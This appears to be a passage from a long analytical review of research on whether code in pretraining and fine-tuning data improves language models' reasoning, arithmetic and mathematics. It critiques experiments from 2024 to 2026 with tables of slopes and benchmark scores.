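Petty and colleagues tested arithmetic more thoroughly. They trained 374-million-parameter models on a shuffled mix of English web pages and GitHub files. Code made up as much as 90% of the data in the fixed-budget design and 50% in the additive one. For each task, they fitted a straight line to the scores against code share. A slope of 0.1 means the line rises by 10 percentage points between no code and all code.

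The arithmetic questions are multiple choice and come from BIG-bench, a public collection of 204 tasks. At a fixed budget, the slope of accuracy against code share ranged from 0.06 for one-digit numbers to 0.14 for four-digit numbers. Scores peaked at a code share between 40% and 50% and then tended to fall, with a more pronounced peak for longer numbers. The slopes were about three times as steep in the additive design, where the fitted line for five-digit numbers rises from 19% correct with no code to 39% when half the data is code. Some of that rise may come from the longer training, because the published arithmetic slopes include no text-only controls. The smaller fixed-budget gains are therefore safer evidence.

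It is less clear that the models learned to calculate. One question is to multiply 68,824 by 42,716, with seven answers to choose from. Two are "banana" and "house", and two others have the wrong number of digits for a product of two five-digit numbers. A model that could only estimate the length of the answer could therefore get one in three right by guessing. Code contains many numbers, so training on it may make models better at estimating the size of numbers, which could account for a good part of the improvement.

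Petty and colleagues were mainly interested in compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. They thought code might teach it because a program combines the same few functions and variables in many ways. In one test, called COGS, the model translates a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula that marks the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. The model trains on examples and then gets sentences unlike any of them. In the easier cases, a familiar word appears in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as the subject when it had only been the object. In the harder cases, a whole phrase does, such as "on the mat" describing the subject when it had only described objects. An answer counts as correct only if every token is right.

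On the harder cases in a version of COGS with simpler formulas, accuracy rose with the code share. The slope was 0.147 at a fixed budget and 0.165 in the additive design, where the fitted line goes from 16% with no code to 24% at a code share of half. Text-only models that trained for as long scored about 15%, so this gain comes from the code and not from the extra training. On the easier cases, where scores were above 90%, the text-only models improved almost as much as the models with code. Every model scored around 1% on the hard cases of the original COGS.

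Petty and colleagues tested whether code helps simply by teaching a model to close its brackets. They counted how many formulas had balanced parentheses and found that, in nearly every condition, training on more code made little difference or produced slightly fewer of them. They concluded that the models had become better at working out who did what to whom. Balanced parentheses are a crude measure of whether a formula is well formed, but the result rules out bracket-closing as the explanation.

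The benefit disappeared when the answer had to be in English. In another test, the model must turn active sentences into passive ones, so that "our vultures admired her walrus" becomes "her walrus was admired by our vultures". This also requires applying a familiar pattern to new combinations, but accuracy fell as the code share rose, with slopes of −0.416 at a fixed budget and −0.263 in the additive design. In the additive design, the fitted score at a 50% code share is 64%, compared with 82% for text-only models trained for just as long. That loss is nearly as large as the gain in five-digit arithmetic.

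Code also lowered scores on several BIG-bench tasks about language and facts.

| Task | Example | Slope, fixed budget | Slope, additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | how many legs a horse has | −0.084 | −0.097 |
| Common morpheme | what "pyre" and "pyrotechnics" have in common | −0.093 | −0.049 |
| Fantasy reasoning | whether the devil owns a soul that got lost in the post | −0.047 | −0.062 |
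| Implicatures | whether an indirect reply means yes or no | −0.013 | +0.006 |

The paper lists all four as tasks that code harms in both designs, but the slopes for implicatures are close to zero and one is positive. The general knowledge result is more informative, because the models trained with code scored lower even in the additive design, which removed no text. Petty and colleagues suggest that a smaller proportion of English weakens what a model learns about language. A model this small may also have limited room for facts, and code may take up some of it, in which case a larger model would lose less.

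### Does code help on average?

Petty and colleagues chose these examples from a large collection, where some scores will rise and others fall however the training data changes. They therefore ran a permutation test on all the BIG-bench tasks except those about code. For each task, they calculated the slope between code share and score. Then they shuffled the code shares within the task, so that a score from a model trained on 80% code might be labeled 10%, and calculated the slope again. The shuffled slopes show how much variation to expect if code has no effect.

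They then compared the real and shuffled slopes in several ways. To see whether a difference could be due to chance, they pooled both sets and split the pool randomly in half 10,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of splits in which the two halves differed by at least as much as the original sets. The results for multiple-choice tasks at a fixed budget were as follows.

| Property of the slopes | p-value |
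|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0002 |
| Upper quartile | 0.006 |
| Mean | 0.10 |
| Lower quartile | 0.74 |

The slopes were more spread out across tasks than chance would make them, so code had real effects. The upper quartile, the slope that a quarter of the tasks exceed, was also higher than chance would make it, so the tasks that benefited most did so by more than luck. But the mean slope was not significantly different from what shuffling produced. On this evidence, code changes what a small model is good at, but it may or may not make the model better overall.

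In their discussion, however, Petty and colleagues write that in aggregate code "tends to improve performance" on BIG-bench to a statistically significant degree. They call it helpful on balance and recommend training chatbots on more code than popular open datasets contain. A significant rise in the upper quartile doesn't support such a general claim, since performance on other tasks could fall. The lower quartile is mildly encouraging because it shows no sign of matching losses. The p-value for the mean was 0.10, so there may also be a small average benefit that the experiment wasn't sensitive enough to detect. The abstract is more accurate, as it mentions only improvements on some tasks and harm on others.

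### The cost of leaving code out

The best share of code in the training data depends on the task. On the everyday questions that Aryabumi and colleagues used, raising the share above a quarter brought no further gain. Multi-digit arithmetic did best with nearly half, and translating sentences into formulas improved as the share rose. Factual knowledge was best with no code. These results fit the idea that code mostly helps with tasks whose answers somewhat resemble code, though the gains on everyday questions suggest that this explanation is not quite complete.

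In the first experiment, cutting code from 25% of the training data to none lowered the model's reasoning score by about 3% and its coding score to zero. The 3% understates the damage, because random guessing would score about 39% on ten of the eleven reasoning tests. A score around 50 is then only some ten points better than guessing, and losing 1.7 points removes roughly a seventh of the model's advantage over guessing. A 3% change is also noticeable next to the effect of model size, since models with 2.8 billion parameters, six times as many, scored only 5% to 9% higher. Even so, the model trained without code kept most of its reasoning ability while being unable to program.

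It is uncertain whether the same holds for large models. Models of this size lack the abilities that first led people to think code improves reasoning, such as solving a problem over several written steps. Petty and colleagues say that models this small also can't follow instructions or learn from examples in the prompt. Neither group tested planning or post-trained its models, and both trained on no more than 440 billion tokens, compared with nearly 6 trillion for Olmo 3.

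In the first version of their paper, Aryabumi and colleagues said they believed their findings should hold for larger models and longer training, because they had held from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The conference version omits that sentence. Later work gives reason for caution about extrapolating to larger models. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), Fan, Paparas and colleagues trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on the same nine data mixtures. Replacing ordinary web pages with ones selected for their educational value raised the smaller model's score by 5.0 points on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but lowered the larger model's score by 4.4 points.

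## 2024–2026: which features of code help, and what can replace them

Several features of code might teach a model to reason: strict nesting, variables to track, steps in a fixed order, plenty of numbers, and English in names and comments. Most of these also occur outside code. If the benefit comes from steps in a fixed order, then recipes, proofs or worked sums might supply it, and a developer could leave code out without weakening reasoning much. Researchers have tried to identify which features help by damaging code and measuring what is lost, by tracing a model's answers back to its training documents, and by training on artificial sequences that share some of the structure of code.

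### Damaging code on purpose

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, collected tasks that can be solved in any programming language and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write solutions in ten languages, from Python to Rust. They kept 120,000 task-solution pairs and, for comparison, took 120,000 general instruction examples without coding. Then they made altered copies of the code data and fine-tuned (trained further) models from five families on each copy. The models came in eight sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the study included 3,331 experiments.

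One of the solutions is a short Python program that deletes the vowels from a string, puts a dot before each remaining letter and converts the letters to lower case. The table shows how some of the alterations changed it. Waheed and colleagues call a change structural if it alters the program's form or layout, and semantic if it alters names, keywords or comments.

| Alteration | Group | Before | After |
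|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces removed | structural | `'.' + char.lower()` | `'.'+char.lower()` |
| Pseudocode | structural | `if char not in vowels:` | `IF not vowel THEN` |
| Flowchart | structural | `if char not in vowels:` | `{Vowel?}` |
| Invented language | structural | `result.append('.' + char.lower())` | `glorf add '.' ⊕ lower(chr)` |
| Variables renamed | semantic | `if char not in vowels:` | `if var_4 not in var_2:` |
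| Nonsense keywords | semantic | `if char not in vowels:` | `garply i not in baz` |
| Misleading comments | semantic | `# Read input` | `# WARNING: Code may summon aliens` |

Nearly every alteration lowered scores compared with intact code. Structural changes lowered them more than semantic ones, especially on mathematics and code, and the difference was clearer in larger models. Waheed and colleagues conclude that code's structure is critical to its benefit.

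The way the changes are grouped weakens this conclusion. Nonsense keywords break a program's syntax but count as a semantic change. Structural changes also tend to be bigger, since a flowchart rewrites the whole solution while a swapped comment leaves the working code intact. The average for the structural group also combines opposite results. Pseudocode and flowcharts often matched or beat real code on everything except writing code, so the damage on other tasks must come mostly from the rest of the group: missing spaces, the invented language, and solutions rewritten as numbered instructions in English.

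The English instructions generally did worst, even though they give the same steps in the same order as the program, so order alone evidently doesn't explain the benefit. Pseudocode and flowcharts also mark exactly where each branch and loop begins and ends, which may be what helps. The accuracy of the content mattered surprisingly little. Models trained on code with absurd comments or garbled keywords stayed competitive, perhaps because they could still learn the regular patterns around the noise. The choice of programming language made only small differences. Python was often best for questions in ordinary language, while Java and Rust were often near the top for mathematics.

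It is less certain that code helped much in the first place. Waheed and colleagues compared four options for 14 base models: no fine-tuning, or fine-tuning on code, natural language, or an even mixture of the two. Code or the mixture came out best on 64% of natural-language tasks, 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks, and every code-writing task. Two of the four options contain code, so one of them would come out best half the time by chance, or two-thirds of the time if the untuned model never wins. The 64% is therefore no evidence that code helps with natural-language tasks. The 86% is better evidence of a benefit, although the code and natural-language datasets differ in their questions as well as in whether their answers are code.

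All of these models were pretrained on a great deal of code, so pseudocode may have worked by bringing out what they had learned from real programs. A model trained without code might benefit less. The coding scores also call for caution. Because the small models often wrote programs that would not run, their answers were graded from 1 to 10 by GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the training solutions. A developer trying to keep coding ability out of a model would also have reason to avoid pseudocode, since writing it well is much of the work of programming.

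### Tracing answers back to documents

To find out where in pretraining a model learned to reason, one could delete a document, train the model again and see whether its answers change. As *Under the Influence* (2026) explains, this needs one retraining for every document, which is impossible at the scale of a language model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They calculate how the finished parameters would shift if one document had counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the probability of a given answer:

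influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) describes how the loss on document x changes with each parameter, and ∇f does the same for the log-probability of the answer. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how easily training can move the parameters in each direction. A document gets a high positive score if learning to predict it makes the answer more likely, and a negative score if less likely.

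In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied the method to two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

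Factual answers tended to depend on documents that stated them. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the answer appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, even when the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the models had learned a procedure from documents that describe or apply it.

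Some of those documents were code, including one of the most influential for slopes, a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. In the top-100 lists, Ruis and colleagues found seven different documents that compute a slope in code and 13 that give the formula in mathematical notation. Across all the reasoning questions, Stack Exchange pages appeared near the top of the rankings ten times as often as chance would predict, and other code sources twice as often.

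These results support the idea that models learn procedures from code, but not the idea that they need code to learn them. The slope formula also appeared in mathematical notation, in more documents than in code. Stack Exchange, the source with by far the largest effect, mostly contains explanations in English and has busy mathematics sites as well as programming ones. Most importantly, code was over-represented to a similar extent among the documents that made correct reasoning less likely. Code therefore strongly affects these answers in both directions, and we can't tell from the scores whether its total effect is positive. Ruis and colleagues leave open which kinds of code help and which hurt.

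*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* asked a similar question about fine-tuning.

That 2025 paper describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on a mix of mathematics and coding examples. The examples that helped most with mathematics came mainly from the mathematics data, but coding examples also helped noticeably.

### Code before arithmetic

Influence scores are estimates that only retraining can check. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) did this in *MathaMAGICal*, using models small enough to retrain many times. Their work included one of the cleanest tests of whether code prepares a model for mathematics. They pretrained two models with 86 million parameters on 300 million tokens each, one on web text and the other on code. Both then went through the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The test was 200 problems that require adding and then multiplying,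 such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying by 3 to get 156. The arithmetic training included problems that require multiplying and then adding, but none that require adding first.

Models pretrained only on web text or only on code solved none of the problems. After the arithmetic training, the model pretrained on code solved 130 and the one pretrained on web text solved 26.

The gap shrinks with more training. In a follow-up, Lee and colleagues took a checkpoint of each model from before its accuracy rose sharply and trained it for 600 more steps, with a random part of the arithmetic data removed. The model pretrained on code solved an average of 160.5 problems and the one pretrained on web text 129.5, so the code model's lead fell from 104 problems to 31. The two models probably didn't start from the same step. Other runs in the paper branch from step 700 for the web model and step 400 for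 the code model. If the follow-up did too, the code model had about 1,000 steps of arithmetic in total, and the web model needed about 1,300 to match what the code model could do after 800.

A difference in timing can look enormous on this test because accuracy rises abruptly. A larger model in the same study, trained on web text and arithmetic together, went from 17 correct answers out of 200 to 89 in about 600 steps. It later answered all 200 correctly without any pretraining on code, so code can't raise the maximum score on this task. Another model of that larger size, pretrained on a billion tokens of web text, scored 141 after the same 800 steps of arithmetic. Code seems to help models learn this task sooner, and more text or a larger model can apparently make up for its absence.

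The arithmetic data came in four formats. Code traces, the format that resembled code, write a calculation as successive assignments to a variable, such as x = 17, then x = x * 2, then x = x + 6. Worked examples and verbal procedures write out similar calculations in other notations, and primitive facts are single operations such as 88 * 2 = 176. Lee and colleagues removed each format in turn and compared the effect with that of removing random data.

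| Removed from the arithmetic data | Correct out of 200, web text first | Correct out of 200, code first |
|---|---|---|
| Random part | 129.5 | 160.5 |
| Code traces | 135.0 | 160.0 |
| Verbal procedures | 140.5 | 170.5 |
| Primitive facts | 113.0 | 153.5 |
| Worked examples | 0 | 0 |

Removing the code traces hurt performance no more than removing random data, even though pretraining on code had helped so much. The traces contain the same operations, in the same allowed orders, as the worked examples and verbal procedures, so a model could learn everything it needed without them. Worked examples were indispensable at least partly because the test uses their format. The deletion therefore shows that a model doesn't need arithmetic in code notation when it has the same arithmetic in another notation, but not which feature of ordinary code had made the pretrained model learn faster. It might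 be the variables and nesting, or simply that code gives more practice with digits and symbols than filtered web text does.

The comparison between code and web text appears to use one pretraining run for each, and the follow-up two seeds. The skill is also narrow, since models that solved up to 99% of problems in a familiar notation solved at most 2% of the same problems written in English.

Lee and colleagues also found that influence scores can be unreliable over a full training run. Their method follows the effect of each block of data through every training step. Over 100 steps, its predictions agreed closely with retraining, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 in the larger model. Over a full run, the correlation was about 0.2, close to chance. Even within short stretches, the ranking of individual blocks did not carry over to a run with a different seed, although the pattern across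 formats did. Ruis and colleagues used a different approximation, so this doesn't invalidate their results, but their findings about whole sources are probably more reliable than their lists of top documents.

### Artificial sequences in place of code

If code helps because it teaches nesting or variable tracking, models should be able to learn those skills without programs. Several groups have tried briefly training models on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining. The best-known sequences are balanced brackets, such as ([()][]), where the model has to remember which brackets are still open. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) connects this work to code, attributing code's usefulness to its compositional and recursive structure, meaning that it is built from parts that can contain parts like themselves.

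In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on simple exercises such as sorting a list, merging two lists or removing repeated symbols. This warm-up took a few million tokens, at most about 1% of the total, and let the models reach the same loss with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. In tests on tiny models, shuffling the symbols in each exercise removed the benefit, so it depended on the order of the symbols, not just on which ones appeared. The exercises also seem to make programming easier to learn, which complicates using them in place of code. A 124-million-parameter model trained on code solved some MBPP problems after a warm-up, while the same model without one solved none in up to 80 attempts.

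Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used sequences even further from language. A cellular automaton is a grid of symbols in which every cell changes at each step according to its neighbours, and here a small random neural network set the rule for those changes. A warm-up on 164 million tokens of these grids improved language modelling by up to 6% and made training up to 1.6 times faster. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes a broader source of material, a generator that produces symbolic reasoning problems with worked solutions and uses an external solver to check the answers.

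Weak baselines may explain much of the gains from warm-ups. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the cellular automaton experiments and found a similar improvement of 5.4%. They then made the random starting values for the token representations much smaller, which improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the warm-up no longer made a difference. They also compared warm-ups with ordinary text, using equal compute. Warm-ups on brackets, automata, an artificial language of names and values, and real code from GitHub all failed to beat ordinary text on predicting web pages.

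The result for code came from models that trained on code for the first 1% or 5% of their computing budget. They began to forget the code as soon as training switched to text. Mixing the same amount of code in throughout training prevented the forgetting, but did not significantly improve their predictions of ordinary text. Aryabumi and colleagues reported a benefit from starting with code, but they used far more of it, kept 10% code in the later stage and measured answers to reasoning questions, so the two results don't contradict each other. Stern and colleagues found a gain from code on such questions only at their smallest budget, where the average score rose from 0.088 to 0.104, compared with 0.106 after a warm-up on ordinary web text.

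Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about brackets in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and tested them on reading, science and commonsense questions. They also varied the training data that followed the warm-up. If brackets can stand in for code, the warm-up should help most when that later data contains no code.

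| Data after the warm-up (3-billion-parameter model) | Average gain from brackets (points) |
|---|---|
| Web text, 6% code, 1% mathematics | 1.9 |
| Web text, 6% code, 17% mathematics | 2.0 |
| Web text only | 1.5 |
| 82% code, 18% mathematics | 0.2 |

The gain was no larger without code, so brackets don't appear to make up for missing code. The tiny gain in the last row could mean that code already teaches what brackets teach, but a model trained without web text is poorly prepared for questions in English whatever its warm-up. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice at looking up a particular earlier position in a sequence, a more specific skill than reasoning. Brackets and automata both require this lookup, and the gains were largest on tests where the answer depends on an earlier passage. A warm-up on removing repeated symbols, which doesn't require it, lowered scores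 by 7.2 points. Yet Jiang and colleagues found that exercise to be one of the most useful, so a warm-up that helps in one setup may be harmful in another.

### Does the advantage last?

A warm-up can help a model reach a given score sooner, with other models catching up later, or it can raise the highest score the model can reach. These effects are hard to tell apart when training stops before scores level off.

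In an additive comparison by Stern and colleagues, brackets and automata helped models that saw 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage over the best baseline had disappeared by a billion tokens. The advantage lasted much longer in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments. Their 3-billion-parameter models were still 1.2 to 1.6 points ahead after 100 billion tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter model was ahead by 0.6 points on average. But the 3-billion-parameter model without a warm-up scored 62.0 after 84 billion tokens, almost matching the 62.3 that the model with a warm-up had reached after 63 billion. The model without a warm-up needed a third more text to nearly catch up, as one would expect if the warm-up gave a head start.

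In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) give the best evidence for a higher ceiling. They replaced brackets with logical derivations, in which the model predicts the next step of a proof, such as "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P". Their 254-million-parameter model trained on 2.5 billion tokens of these and then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. By the end of training, it averaged 87.4% on 17 simple tasks, such as changing the form of a word or answering a question about a passage, compared with 77.3% for the model without a warm-up and 80.3% for one that started with brackets.

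A ten-point gap after so much text is impressive, but it may not last. Scores were still rising when training ended. They also fluctuated by a few points, which makes any single final gap uncertain. The baseline ended at 77.3% but must have reached 80% earlier, because Cheng and colleagues report that the logic model reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens than the baseline. The choice of tasks may also have favoured the warm-ups, because the comparison kept only tasks on which at least one model with a warm-up had reached 80%. At predicting ordinary text, the logic model was only 1% better than the baseline and no better than the model warmed up on brackets.

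Neither this study nor Yamaguchi and colleagues' tested multi-step mathematics, so logic and brackets are unproven as replacements for code in that area. Mathematics itself is a more direct substitute, and a much larger test in 2026 included structured mathematics samples among its alternatives to code.

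## 2026: a 10-trillion-token test in which pure code lowered mathematics scores

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues presented a much larger experiment at the machine learning conference ICML. They sorted a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens by type, removed the pure code and replaced it with more of everything else. The models trained without pure code were far worse at programming but scored higher on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues conclude that executable code is not a general aid to reasoning, and that earlier studies had credited it with benefits that came from text mixing code, mathematics and explanation. The first claim has decent support, but the second is mostly untested because they never removed the mixed text.

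### Sorting the data

Five of the corpus's seven domains are web pages, Wikipedia, books, multilingual text and mathematics. The other two, Code and Code-NL (for "natural language"), split what most studies call code. Code contains files that are meant to solve a programming problem and are more than 60% code once comments and boilerplate are removed. These files come mainly from GitHub, and the cleaning discards any that do not parse. Code-NL contains code-adjacent text: notebooks, question-and-answer pages, Markdown documents and fragments of HTML. The same sorting function would therefore count as Code in a GitHub repository but as Code-NL in a tutorial.

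The main models are mixtures of experts. In each layer, 64 small networks called experts sit side by side, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. With x as the layer's internal representation of the token, the output is

output = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x) + E_s(x),

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, gᵢ is the router's weight for expert i, and E_s is a shared expert that processes every token. This design allows a model to have many parameters while using only some of them at a time. Zhao and colleagues also trained versions with 32 and 16 experts, and two ordinary ("dense") models with 1 billion and 5 billion parameters.

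The corpus contains 10 trillion tokens, but the models probably saw only a small part of it. The only training recipe in the paper, for a 16-expert model, has 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each, or about 49 million sequences. Each sequence would have to be about 200,000 tokens long for training to cover 10 trillion tokens. At a more usual length of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, training would cover 0.2 to 0.4 trillion tokens, similar to the 2024 experiments.

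### Mathematics with and without pure code

The comparison used a fixed budget, so removing pure code increased the remaining domains' shares proportionally. The table compares the 64-expert model with and without pure code.

| Test | Effect of including pure code |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.4% |
| CMath | −3% |
| MathBench | −10.23% |
| College Math | −12.48% |
| MATH | −22.64% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.16% |
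| Minerva-Math | −71.53% |
| All mathematics tests | −14.38% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | −2.11% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | −2.39% |

Scores on school word problems hardly changed, and the losses were largest on the hardest tests. The losses must be relative changes, because a fall of 71.53 percentage points on Minerva-Math would need a starting score of at least 71.53, and the smaller models trained without pure code scored between 7 and 14 on that test. In the 32-expert model, including pure code cut the Minerva-Math score by 27%, a difference of only ten questions out of 272.

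The paper gives no absolute scores for the 64-expert model, but its appendix has them for the four smaller ones. Each cell below shows the score with pure code, then without it. The last row is a plain average of the mathematics tests that the appendix lists for each model.

| Test | 32 experts | 16 experts | Dense, 5B | Dense, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.6 / 56.5 | 46.4 / 49.7 | 64.6 / 63.1 | 27.0 / 29.6 |
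| MATH500 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 22.8 / 25.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 10.2 / 9.3 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 4.2 / 0.6 |
| Minerva-Math | 9.9 / 13.6 | 9.9 / 13.2 | 18.0 / 14.3 | 7.4 / 7.0 |
| Average | 33.8 / 35.9 | 30.4 / 31.3 | 42.5 / 43.9 | 24.1 / 25.4 |

The loss on MATH also appeared in all four models, which did worse on MATH500, a 500-question selection from that test, when their data included pure code. The average gap was 5.1 points, more than three standard errors if the four comparisons are independent. But all four did better on OlympiadBench with pure code, whereas the main model's score fell by 47%. On Minerva-Math, two did better and two did worse. On average, pure code lowered these models' mathematics scores by 0.9 to 2.1 points, or 3% to 6% in relative terms, well short of the headline 14%.

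Zhao and colleagues write that the smaller models confirm the main findings, which is true of the direction of the average but not of the individual tests. The appendix also needs to be read with care, because several averages for the 16-expert and 32-expert models are identical to two decimal places even though the underlying scores differ, and some columns appear to be swapped. The paper mentions no repeat runs, so the smaller models are the best available check on whether the results are due to chance. Their scores suggest that the very large losses on OlympiadBench and Minerva-Math are unreliable.

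The small losses on everyday questions look more reliable. Three of the four smaller models did slightly better on PIQA without pure code, and the fourth scored the same. On science questions from the ARC tests, the models trained without pure code matched or beat those trained with it in every case. These differences are mostly a few points, but they are consistent with the 2024 finding that code displaces factual knowledge.

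### Less code or more mathematics?

If code makes up a share c of the full mixture, removing it multiplies the amount of every other domain by 1/(1 − c). The paper does not give c for this corpus, but Zhao and colleagues say that 10% to 30% is typical. At 20%, the model without pure code trains on 25% more mathematics, which could entirely explain its higher mathematics score.

Another of their experiments helps estimate how much the extra mathematics raises scores. They removed the mathematics domain instead of the code, again filling the space with everything else. MATH500 scores fell, for instance from 38.0 to 11.6 in the 5-billion-parameter model, and the average drop across the four smaller models was 20.2 points. If scores rise in proportion to the amount of mathematics, another 25% would add about 5 points, which is roughly the whole gap between the models with and without pure code.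 The close match is partly luck, because the 20% share is a guess and extra data usually brings diminishing returns. Still, displaced mathematics could plausibly explain most of the effect without the code doing any harm. Zhao and colleagues give much the same explanation in their appendix, saying that more code in a fixed training budget leaves less room for mathematics.

An additive comparison, which adds code while keeping the amount of mathematics constant, would separate the two explanations, but nobody has published one with a corpus like this. The nearest evidence is from Petty and colleagues, whose small models got better at arithmetic with more code in both the fixed-budget and the additive design. In their fixed-budget runs, code replaced ordinary web pages, and there was no separate supply of mathematics. Code may well raise mathematics scores when it replaces ordinary web pages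 and lower them when it replaces mathematics, which would explain both results.

The fixed-budget result suggests that a developer can leave out pure code without weakening the model's mathematical ability, if the replacement data includes more mathematics.

The experiment without mathematics data also tested how mathematics affects programming. In the 64-expert model, including mathematics data raised competitive programming scores by 37.11% on CodeForces and 11.26% on LiveCodeBench. It lowered scores by 17.30% on CruxEval, which has questions about the behaviour of short programs, and by 6.12% on MBPP. Zhao and colleagues suggest that contest problems draw on symbolic and algorithmic skills learned from mathematics, while the other tests need more mixed reasoning.

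The smaller models give little support for this. With mathematics data, all four did better on CruxEval, by 1.0 to 4.8 points, but three did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench. On CodeForces, eight of the twelve smaller models in the appendix have the same score, 1.17, which looks like the lowest possible score. The 5-billion-parameter model scored 5.85 without mathematics data and 1.17 with it. We can't conclude much about the effect of mathematics on programming from changes that reverse so easily.

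### How much programming survived

In the paper, "without code" excludes only pure code. Those models still trained on notebooks, programming questions with their answers, and tutorials. They trained on more of this code-adjacent text than the full-data models did, because the amount of it grew along with the other domains when pure code was removed.

They could consequently still write programs. Each cell again gives the score with pure code first and without it second.

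| Test | 32 experts | 16 experts | Dense, 5B | Dense, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0 / 17.7 | 37.8 / 13.4 | 48.8 / 25.0 | 24.4 / 2.4 |
| Filling a gap in a program | 59.1 / 46.5 | 57.9 / 46.8 | 63.0 / 52.8 | 51.1 / 39.8 |
| CruxEval | 24.8 / 10.6 | 19.1 / 9.1 | 35.9 / 28.1 | 13.4 / 5.4 |
| Exercises in several programming languages | 28.1 / 7.2 | 25.6 / 5.7 | 28.8 / 9.1 | 14.9 / 2.4 |

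(For the 16-expert model, the first two rows appear under each other's headings in the paper. Only one of the two columns contains percentages that HumanEval's 164 problems can produce.)

The 5-billion-parameter model trained without pure code solved 41 HumanEval problems, about half as many as the model trained with it. The text-only model of 2024, whose training data also excluded code-adjacent text, could hardly write a working program. Without pure code, the two mixture-of-experts models kept a little over a third of their HumanEval scores, and the 1-billion-parameter model kept a tenth. Larger models may be better at learning to program from scattered examples, though two dense models are too few to establish a trend. Scores fell least on filling gaps in code, perhaps because the surrounding code supplies most of what the model needs.

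Some of the surviving ability may also come from the mathematics domain. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes a large collection of mathematical web pages that keeps their code snippets intact. Between 1.4 and 4.3 million documents in each version contain code, although the pages weren't selected for it. Models trained on the collection scored up to 37.16 on a stricter version of HumanEval, 3.0 points higher than models trained on a competing mathematics dataset, and the paper attributes the improvement to the snippets.

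The experiment shows that a model can lose half or more of its coding ability with no loss in average mathematics. But the training data still included notebooks and programming questions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to mathematics in a model that cannot program at all.

### Comparing 2024 with 2026

Zhao and colleagues attribute their disagreement with earlier work to the definition of code, since Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup as code. The experiments also differed in their use of code-adjacent text, such as notebooks and programming questions. The text-only model of 2024 was trained without most of this text, while both 2026 models were trained with it. If such text already teaches whatever code can teach about reasoning, adding code would help the 2024 model and make no difference to the 2026 one.

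Some evidence supports this idea. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced part of the pure code in a code-only model with markup or code-adjacent text, the reasoning score rose. *MathCoder2* (2024) tested the idea more directly by continuing a language model's training on mathematical material in three forms: reasoning steps in ordinary language, code that carries out the same steps, and the two joined together. The joined version gave the best results. Petty and colleagues had speculated that pairing a block of code with a description of what it does might matter for tasks outside programming. The GitHub files in their experiments included comments, whereas Zhao and colleagues removed comments from theirs.

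Other evidence fits less well. In the same 2024 runs, the largest gain in reasoning came from synthetic Python problems, which are closer to pure code than to web prose. The problems presumably came with written descriptions, which might account for the gain. More importantly, the 2026 experiment has no model without code-adjacent text. Keeping this text in both models isolates the effect of pure code, as Zhao and colleagues argue, but it also means that their claim about the benefits of mixed text depends on other people's results and on their own experiment with mathematics samples. A proper test would need four models, one trained with both pure code and code-adjacent text, one with neither, and one with each alone.

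The disagreement is also smaller than it seems. Neither study found much effect on GSM8K, the only mathematics test that Aryabumi and colleagues used, and both found that code lowers factual knowledge. On everyday questions, a 25% share of code raised the average score by about 3% in 2024, and pure code lowered scores on PIQA and HellaSwag by about 2% in 2026. Differences of that size could come from the definition of code, the text it displaced, or chance. The large losses in 2026 were on competition mathematics, which was much too hard for the 2024 models.

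### Mathematics that looks like code

If code helps because it is orderly, then orderly mathematics might help more. To find some, Zhao and colleagues trained a small text classifier on 200,000 samples each of code and loosely structured web text. They then used it to select the documents in their mathematics data that scored as most like code, which they call "cognitive scaffolds".

One example in the paper asks for all integers n such that n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. The solution is written in numbered, indented steps. It calls the divisor d and replaces n⁵ with n², because n³ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by d. The condition then reduces to d dividing 2n + 1, which only a few small values of n can satisfy. The classifier would be less likely to select the same argument written as a paragraph of prose.

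| Feature | Original mathematics data | Selected samples |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol density | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Average steps in a derivation | 3.4 | 4.4 |
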